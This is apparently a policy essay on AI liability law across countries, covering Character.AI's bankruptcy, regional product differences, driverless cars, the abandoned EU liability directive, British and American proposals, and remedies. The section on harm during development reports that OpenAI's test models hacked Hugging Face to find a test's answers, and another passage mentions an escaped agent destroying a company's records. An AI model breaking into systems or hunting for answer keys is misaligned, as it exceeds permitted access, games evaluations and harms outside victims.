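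Whatever caused Character.AI's bankruptcy, injured people may collect little. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, CBS News reported. In early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The two sums total about $52 million. Even if none of that went to lenders or bankruptcy costs, it would cover fewer than nine awards the size of the $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube.

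The chatbot also remains available in the strict market. Character.AI says that the service will keep running, and the sale still needs the court's approval. American bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take a business without its old debts, so the new owner may not have to pay for past injuries, but it can face claims for new ones. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that, two days after the filing, state attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. Character.AI has said that the accounts of users under 18 will not pass to the buyer. High liability may therefore have helped to ruin the company that ran the chatbot without removing the chatbot from any country.

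### Features that some countries get late or not at all

Developers vary features much more often than they vary a model's training. The next table lists some well-known cases and the reasons companies or regulators gave.

| Product | Difference between countries | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI blocked it in Italy for about four weeks | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | EU users got it about two months after most other countries | Data protection |
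| Apple Intelligence, 2024–25 | iPhone users in the EU waited until spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that process images, 2024–25 | The licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU | Unpredictable regulation, especially of data |
| Age prediction in ChatGPT, 2026 | The EU came later | Regional requirements |
| Grok, 2026 | X blocked some images of real people in certain countries | Local laws against such images |

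None of these companies gave liability as its reason or the AI Act as its main reason. Axios reported in July 2024 that Meta was concerned about using Europeans' data for training, not about the AI Act, which the EU had just completed. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, whose data protection law was almost the same. It said there was less uncertainty there, so how regulators applied the law seems to have mattered more than its wording.

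Meta's licence also shows why a formal exclusion may do little to reduce risk. It let people in the EU use products that other companies had built on the excluded models. A company in Texas could therefore put an excluded model in a medical app and sell the app in Spain, which would weaken any claim by Meta that it could not have foreseen Spanish users.

In January 2026 the social network X restricted two very similar functions of its chatbot Grok, one worldwide and the other only in some countries. Users had been asking Grok for sexualised pictures of women and children. According to X's statement, as quoted by DW, the company blocked all users from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. X said it would block requests for new images of real people in such clothing only in places where this was illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the same division.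 TechSpot reported that Britain was one of the places with a block.

X's geographic block depends on the user's location, so it stops a user in London from making an illegal image but does not stop a user abroad from making one of a person in London, who would be the one harmed. The worldwide rule on editing protects victims better, if it works. The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter photographs the day after the announcement, and noted that X had not mentioned the separate Grok website.

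Several governments had threatened to suspend Grok, and PBS reported that its developer, xAI, would block content that broke local laws. X could also have expected lawsuits from the people in the pictures, but the differences between countries match where the content is banned.

When developers release a product in Europe several months after the United States, Americans encounter its faults first, and Europeans may get a corrected version. A developer whose priority was avoiding large American jury awards would do the opposite and delay the American release until it had fixed the faults. Most of the companies in the table are American and earn a great deal at home, which probably explains why they accept the risk of lawsuits there. For these products, the order of release is better evidence that developers fear European regulators than that they fear lawsuits.

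### Two driverless-car companies

After trouble with California's regulator, Uber moved its cars to another state, while Waymo stopped some of its services in every state. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. The permit cost $150 and required companies to report crashes and times when a person had to take over. Uber argued that it didn't need one because its cars had a person ready to take control. After a week the state revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor welcomed them.

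In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's operator had been watching a video on a phone. They criticised Uber's supervision of its operators and found that Arizona had overseen the tests too loosely. A California permit would not necessarily have prevented the crash, since an operator can look at a phone there too. Uber had obtained a California permit in 2017 and returned to the state.

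Uber was avoiding a permit rule, not liability. Arizona's constitution bars the state from capping damages for death or injury, so a badly hurt pedestrian could expect at least as much from a jury there as in many other states. Uber settled with some of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

Waymo faced a similar choice on 11 November 2026, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted its freeway driving after three cars entered a construction closure near San Francisco and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department saw an imminent hazard because such incidents had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to fix the problem in May.

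The order covered only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but Waymo voluntarily stopped using freeways in its other markets too. It had offered freeway rides in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

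California objected to Uber's lack of a permit, and that objection had no force in Arizona. Its objection to Waymo was about how the cars drove, and a car that drives into roadworks near San Francisco may well do the same near Phoenix. If Waymo had kept operating in Phoenix and killed a worker, the family's lawyers could have shown the jury that a regulator had already called the behaviour an imminent hazard. That would have helped to prove carelessness and might have supported punitive damages. Liability may therefore have given a Californian order some force in other states, although Waymo said only that it was evaluating its performance. Waymo also had an established business to protect, while Uber was still running tests.

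Stopping the freeway rides doesn't necessarily make people safer, because passengers who switch to an ordinary taxi could face more risk. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported the company's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But Waymo opened freeways to the public only in late 2025, so most of the miles behind that figure were probably on other roads. The figure is also weak evidence about the danger to construction workers.

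### Harm before a developer has chosen a market

A developer that is still testing an AI agent may have no customers for it, and so no market to withdraw from. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as a research prototype that it had never intended to release to the public. The models were searching for the answers to a test, and they targeted Hugging Face because it seemed likely to have them, regardless of where its customers or computers were.

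The precautions that matter are those around the test itself, and they protect potential victims in every country at once. None of the late measures in the table would have helped by treating countries differently. Filters based on a customer's location can't protect outsiders from a model that has no customers. OpenAI later introduced stricter controls on its systems and accepted that they would slow its research. Fortune (2026) reported that one of its engineers confirmed in August that the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security.

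Liability was at most part of the reason. Fortune noted that hacking is a serious crime when a person does it, that the law on AI agents is unclear, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to reassure investors whether or not any victim sues. Hugging Face's chief executive strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record, and the two companies investigated together.

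On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in California. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, explains that the group wants a court order against unauthorised access to computers, and hopes that this would change how the whole industry develops its models. The group relies on the state's unfair competition law and says that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. California's supreme court accepted in 2023 that a group can sue under that law over resources it has had to divert. OpenAI can't use the defence that its AI acted on its own, because California abolished that defence in 2025. But the order the group wants would work more like regulation than liability.

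It is uncertain whether developers must pay for such accidents, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that American courts should extend strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI, as Weil also proposes. A victim suing for negligence could point to OpenAI's monitoring because, according to a Reuters report that Porcaro cites, the company took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible.

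Some members of the European Parliament want a liability law that would cover testing and development. Siegmann and Anderljung warned in 2022 that research would probably leave the EU if the AI Act applied to it directly. Their prediction applies less well to liability, because moving a laboratory would not normally change which country's law governs a victim's claim, though it could make damages harder to collect.

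None of the cases above shows a developer moving a risky test or release to another country because of liability law. Uber comes closest, but it was avoiding a permit requirement. Such moves may still happen. A company that chose a site because victims there rarely sue would have little reason to say so, and the same site might also have cheap electricity or lenient regulators. The best evidence would probably be internal documents comparing the legal exposure of possible sites, which might become public only if someone was hurt and sued.

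## How legislatures respond to one another's liability rules

When one country changes its liability rules for AI developers, other legislatures can copy the change, undercut it or go further. Their choices affect how long the differences between countries last.

### Attracting developers or protecting local victims

A legislature that wants jobs and tax revenue may weaken liability to attract companies. India did this for nuclear suppliers in 2025. In spring 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect large AI developers from claims over disasters, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. A developer would be protected if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

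Michael McConnell, an American law professor, described the opposite pressure in *A Choice-of-Law Approach to Products-Liability Reform* (1988). He argued that US states have a reason to make product liability too strict, because the injured person is usually a local voter and the manufacturer is usually based elsewhere. Richard Neely, a judge on West Virginia's highest court, admitted the same year that he would keep moving money from out-of-state companies to injured local people for as long as the law let him, and that doing so helped him get re-elected.

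Legislatures have more reason to adopt strict liability rules when a developer charges the same price everywhere, because subscribers abroad then share the cost. Suppose Spain has 3% of a chatbot's subscribers, and a new Spanish law adds €30 million a year to the damages its developer pays. If the developer recovers the money by raising its price equally everywhere, Spanish subscribers pay only €0.9 million of it. Subscribers in a country with a quarter of the total would pay €7.5 million, so large markets have less to gain from strict rules than small ones. The gain mostly disappears if the developer charges a different price in each country.

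Lenient liability rules also do little for a state's own manufacturers, since most of their customers live elsewhere and sue under other laws. Writing after the House of Representatives passed a tort reform bill in 1995, the legal scholar Gary Schwartz called states' resulting tendency to favour local plaintiffs "structural bias". He cited it, along with the lack of uniformity among the 50 states, as a reason state law was inadequate for products. Krauss (2002), in *Product Liability and Game Theory*, analyses the problem as a game between states, in which each may do better by favouring its own residents, even if all would be better off showing restraint.

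McConnell proposed applying the law of the place where the product was first sold to a consumer. Buyers in a state with generous damages awards would then pay for those awards through higher local prices. This would change little for a chatbot, which people mostly buy and use in the same country. It would also subject bystanders to a law they had no part in choosing.

The two pressures can operate in the same country because they affect different claims. Strict rules on injuries to users mostly cost foreign developers money and apply wherever the engineers work. Strict rules on accidents during testing fall on laboratories that could move. A legislature responding to both pressures would therefore be generous to users and lenient about development, though Ben-David and colleagues' results on carbon emissions suggest it might gain little from leniency.

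Lancieri and colleagues analyse a related trade-off for AI regulation. If rules differ between countries, companies that can move freely can exploit the weakest rules. A government can prevent this by requiring companies to follow its rules if they want to sell in its market. But if many governments do so, the world market fragments, with different products in different countries and duplicated compliance work. Liability fragments the market less because it doesn't force developers to change their products, but it also gives governments less control over what developers sell.

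### The EU's abandoned directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 as a companion to the new product liability directive. It was milder than the strict liability for operators of high-risk AI that the European Parliament had requested two years earlier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality. A claimant who proved that a company had been careless would not always have had to prove how the carelessness led to the AI's harmful output.

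The proposal mattered most for people and businesses that the product liability rules don't cover. For example, the logistics company whose records an escaped agent destroyed can't claim under those rules, but it could have used the presumption in a negligence claim.

In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider whether to try another approach (Euronews, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025.

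Some people blamed American pressure for the decision to drop the proposal, because US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have had some influence but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2025* (2025) has the same date as Vance's speech, 11 February, so the speech itself probably came too late to affect the decision, though the Commission already knew Washington's views. The Commission also dropped long-stalled proposals on electronic privacy and patents, which suggests that it was clearing out stalled proposals more generally.

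National governments' lack of interest is a better explanation. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes diplomats as indifferent, and reports that people had questioned the need for a second law when the product liability directive was already being extended to software. Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela also blamed the governments in the Parliament's debate of 22 October 2026.

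The European Parliament was divided over the proposed AI Liability Directive. In May 2025, its internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary and recommended rejecting it. In December, its legal affairs committee voted against suing the Commission for withdrawing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

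The agent hacks of 2026 reopened the argument. In the October debate, Socialists and Greens demanded a new law, and Stanciuc reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was enough and that European developers were already falling behind. In an earlier interview that Soares cites, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that the Act was not enough because its fines punish a company but don't compensate its victims.

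Opinion on withdrawing the EU's proposed AI liability directive didn't split exactly along party lines. Axel Voss, a centre-right German who led work on the proposal in Parliament, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" in 2025. According to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*, he warned that it would leave a patchwork of 27 national systems that would suffocate Europe's own start-ups. His argument complicates the idea that weak liability attracts developers, since a small company may prefer one strict rule to 27 uncertain ones.

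Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* describes a July 2025 study that found both the withdrawn proposal and the product liability directive inadequate. The study recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, which is close to what Parliament originally requested. However, Parliament can't start the process because only the Commission can propose this kind of law. According to Jahangir, Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology work, repeatedly said in Dublin in October 2026 that the AI Act can deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

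The EU strengthened claims by users, many of whom would be suing foreign developers, and dropped a law that would have helped outsiders harmed during development. This is the result to expect if both pressures were at work. But the abandoned directive would also have exposed European banks, hospitals and employers to claims over their use of AI, and governments may have thought that one new liability law was enough.

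### Britain's proposals compared with the EU directive

On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission published *Product liability*, which provisionally proposes reforms to the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The table compares its proposals with the EU's Directive 2024/2853.

| Point | Law Commission's proposal | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Software and AI systems, however delivered, and the design features of online platforms | Software and AI systems; no separate mention of platform features |
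| Supply | Includes downloads and other digital delivery | Includes digital and free supply in the course of business |
| Who can be liable | Adds fulfilment providers, online marketplaces and UK authorised representatives | Much the same, with EU representatives |
| Defect | A more structured test | A list of factors for courts to weigh |
| Proof | Rebuttable presumption of defect, and "risk-sharing" where evidence is exceptionally difficult | Rebuttable presumptions of defect and of causation, and a duty to disclose evidence |
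| Psychological injury | A new framework for psychiatric harm | Medically recognised harm |
| Property for mixed private and work use | Covered | Covered |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Covered | Covered, except data used for professional purposes |
| Defences | Kept and updated for digital products | Kept, but countries may drop the development-risk defence |
| Time limit | Restarts after a substantial modification by the producer; 25 years for latent harm | Restarts after a substantial modification; 25 years for latent injury |

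Some similarity was likely anyway, because both laws grew out of the 1985 directive and have the same gaps. But two groups of lawyers would be unlikely to independently choose 25 years or single out fulfilment providers. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) cites the EU's changes. The law firm Freshfields sees clear echoes of them in the review, and also notes that the Law Commission must consider how to promote innovation.

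The proposals only partly follow the EU's rules. They cover the design features of platforms, which is closer to the approach of the federal judge in California who assessed social media feature by feature. The EU's presumptions decide who wins a disputed point, and the claimant then recovers everything or nothing, whereas a risk-sharing mechanism would presumably let a court award part of the loss when neither side can prove its case.

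If these proposals become law, the 15-year-old harmed by a companion chatbot would no longer need to worry about whether the chatbot is a product. Her claim would be more likely to succeed, but the award might not change much. She would also have to wait, because the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. The government can then reject the Commission's advice.

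A second British plan could help businesses. In the budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, links the plan to alarm over cyberattacks, including one on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover that cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. The promise is one bullet point in a 166-page document, and it is unclear whether ministers are considering a right to sue, legal duties on software companies, or both.

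Martin expects officials to make any rules compatible with the EU's cybersecurity law so that companies don't have to meet two sets of requirements. He also expects the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to oppose them, and sees possible friction with the United States. A right to sue for insecure software wouldn't necessarily help the hacked logistics company, because its own software may have been sound and its complaint is about the developer that lost control of the agent.

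### Washington's competing bills

Congress has considered both expanding and limiting developers' liability. In September 2025, bereaved parents told a Senate committee how chatbots had treated their children. About two weeks later, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law and allow claims for careless design and missing warnings. States could still pass stronger protections. Foreign developers would have to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits. This would make it easier to sue them, but not to collect damages from a company without American assets.

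The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about the model and its limits, and they would lose the protection if they were reckless.

McConnell's theory does not predict these positions well. Durbin represents Illinois and Hawley represents Missouri. Neither state is a main base for AI developers, so both senators could expect outsiders to pay. But so could Lummis, who represents Wyoming. California, which has the most to lose from driving developers away, abolished the defence that an AI acted on its own.

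Federal lawmakers could also stop states from setting their own rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws it considered too burdensome. It also recommended barring states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill that month would override some state laws and create a federal right to sue developers.

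The effect of a federal override depends on its wording. A federal law that cancels state AI statutes might leave negligence and product liability claims in place, because those come mainly from court decisions and apply to every industry. A law that also blocked those claims could remove much of the liability that makes the United States the stricter market for serious injuries. The Supreme Court's Roundup ruling shows that federal law can block such claims even when a state wants to allow them.

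Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far* reports that lawmakers proposed more AI safeguards over the summer and early autumn of 2026 as public concern grew. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Stanciuc, drawing on Politico's reporting, compares Altman's suggestion to van Sparrentak's idea.

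The two may differ greatly in practice. A framework could make claims easier for victims, or it could cap them and replace state juries. The American nuclear industry accepted a federal liability system in 1957 partly because it included a cap. A large developer might also prefer rules that apply to its closest rivals over a shield like the one in the Illinois bill, which protects careless rivals too. Altman's suggestion is evidence that the hack changed what OpenAI was willing to discuss, but not that the company would accept unlimited liability.

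Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress sits in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Narrow liability laws have fared better than broad ones in the past. President Clinton vetoed a general product liability bill in 1996, but in the same decade Congress passed specific protections for makers of small aircraft and suppliers of implant materials. A limited shield from liability, or a rule about cyberattacks alone, therefore looks more likely than a complete federal system, although a serious accident could change that quickly.

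### How far the systems are converging

The EU, Britain and the United States are moving closer on whether an AI system is a product. The EU has settled the question, the Law Commission proposes to settle it in Britain, and the AI LEAD Act would settle it in the United States. American courts are already ruling on it, but they disagree. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) gives the example of an online gambling app that was a product in one state but not in another. The law professor Mindy Duffourc adds that the usual tests for defects suit products with fixed properties and work poorly when the complaint is about how an AI behaves.

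The rules on damages differ much more. Neither the Law Commission's proposals nor the EU directive would bring American juries or large punitive awards to Europe. The three systems also still differ on accidents during testing, where the EU dropped its proposal and American victims rely mainly on negligence. A developer could soon face similar definitions in London, Paris and Houston and still expect to pay far more in Houston for the same injury.

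Copying best explains the content of the British proposals. Incidents explain the timing of several others, including the AI LEAD Act, Altman's suggestion, the renewed demands in the European Parliament and the British budget promise. But so far incidents have mostly led to proposals rather than laws, and the existing EU directive was finished before the hacks. Lobbying may explain why proposals stall, though its effect is hard to separate from that of politicians' own belief that liability would hold back their industries. Records of which companies sought which amendments would help distinguish the two.

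### Remedies for arbitrage

Countries don't need identical laws to make arbitrage less attractive. Each of the following remedies deals with a different way of avoiding liability.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Can one country act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum rules | Selling a less safe version, or testing, where victims have almost no claim | Differences above the minimum | No |
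| Compulsory insurance or bonds | Selling through a company that can't pay | Tests and sales in other countries | Yes, for companies that sell there |
| Parent-company liability | Putting the risk in a poor subsidiary | Hiring an independent contractor | Partly, since a foreign court may have to enforce it |
| Shared compensation fund | Victims going unpaid after a bankruptcy or an unenforceable judgment | Carelessness by companies that pay a flat fee | No, if several countries are to share it |
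| Reports of foreign incidents | Hiding a fault that has injured people abroad | Leaving a known fault in place | Yes |

Common minimum rules address the cause most directly, but they are the hardest to agree on. EU governments share a court and a parliament, yet they couldn't agree on the AI Liability Directive. A worldwide minimum would probably be low and have little effect on damages awards. If every country adopts the same rule, any mistake in it applies everywhere, and companies have only one rule to lobby against.

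Compulsory insurance or a bond would make money available to victims wherever the developer keeps its assets. Boomhower's study of Texas oil drillers suggests that such requirements can also reduce accidents. The amount would be hard to set for AI, because nobody knows what the worst accident would cost. A low requirement would leave large losses uncovered, while a high one could shut out small companies. At a fee of 2%, a €50 million bond costs €1 million a year, which is little for a large developer but probably more than a ten-person company could pay. Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover, and the requirement would then amount to a ban.

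Making parent companies liable would counter the behaviour Akey and Appel found after the *Bestfoods* ruling, when some subsidiaries polluted more. Since 2017, France has required French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide to plan for serious risks in their subsidiaries and main suppliers abroad. Victims can sue if a company's failure to do so caused their injury. A threshold based on staff numbers suits AI badly, because a developer with a few thousand employees can serve hundreds of millions of people.

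The general objection to parent liability is that investors put money into risky ventures because they can't lose more than they invest. Removing that protection could discourage useful projects along with dangerous ones. It could also lead a company to buy a risky service from an independent start-up instead of owning the start-up, which would leave victims no better off.

A shared fund pays victims when nobody else can. In the international system for oil spills, companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea contribute to a fund that pays once the shipowner's liability reaches its limit. This fund is also capped. About €172 million was available for the *Prestige* spill, which Spanish courts found had caused around €1.5 billion in damage.

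A fund that charges every developer the same fee per user gives none of them a reason to be careful. The American nuclear system partly avoids this by collecting money after an accident, when each reactor's owner may owe up to about $158 million, whoever caused it. AI developers in a similar scheme would have a reason to check on one another, though they might object to letting competitors inspect their security. They would also have to agree on how to divide the cost. Charging by number of users would miss a laboratory with a dangerous unreleased model and no customers.

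### What Ford and Firestone did not have to report

In August 1999 Ford began replacing Firestone tyres on its Explorer sport utility vehicles in Saudi Arabia and neighbouring countries. The tread was peeling off at speed, and some of the vehicles had rolled over. Ford extended the replacements to Malaysia, Thailand and Venezuela in 2000. Ford did not tell the American road safety regulator, whose rules did not then require it to. An internal Ford memo from March 1999 recorded that Firestone's lawyers had reservations about the Saudi programme, partly because they thought the American government would have to be notified.

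Firestone recalled 14.4 million tyres in the United States on 9 August 2000, a year after the Saudi replacements began. The regulator eventually linked the tyres to 271 American deaths. Earlier notice might have prevented some of them, but the companies attributed the foreign failures to heat, high speeds and underinflated tyres, which was plausible because conditions in the Gulf differ from those in most of the United States.

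Congress passed the TREAD Act within three months of the recall. A manufacturer that decides on a safety recall or similar campaign abroad must now tell the regulator within five working days if it sells the same or a substantially similar product in the United States. It must also regularly report data on claims, including claims that such products caused deaths abroad.

The Act's record shows that a duty to report isn't enough. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014, and paid $70 million in penalties. General Motors did submit reports about cars with faulty ignition switches, which its compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths, but the regulator didn't recognise the pattern for years. Even before the Firestone recall, an insurance company's researcher had told the regulator about 21 tyre failures, but the regulator had not opened an investigation.

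For AI, a similar law could require a developer to report a serious injury abroad, or a safety change it makes in only one country. Developers could still offer different versions in different countries. But if one fixed its chatbot's advice on epilepsy medication in Paris and not in Houston, the American regulator would learn of it within days. If the report became public, a Houston patient's lawyer could use it to argue that the developer knew of the danger, and the developer could hardly claim in an EU court that nobody could have discovered the defect.

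Developers would object that "substantially similar" is hard to apply to models that change every few weeks, and that large numbers of minor reports could obscure the important ones. More seriously, the duty begins only when the company knows something, which gives it another reason not to investigate. A reporting law would therefore probably need to require some investigation too. Even then, it would miss many injuries, because a doctor treating a seizure may never learn that the patient had followed a chatbot's advice, whereas police can examine the wreck after a tyre bursts.
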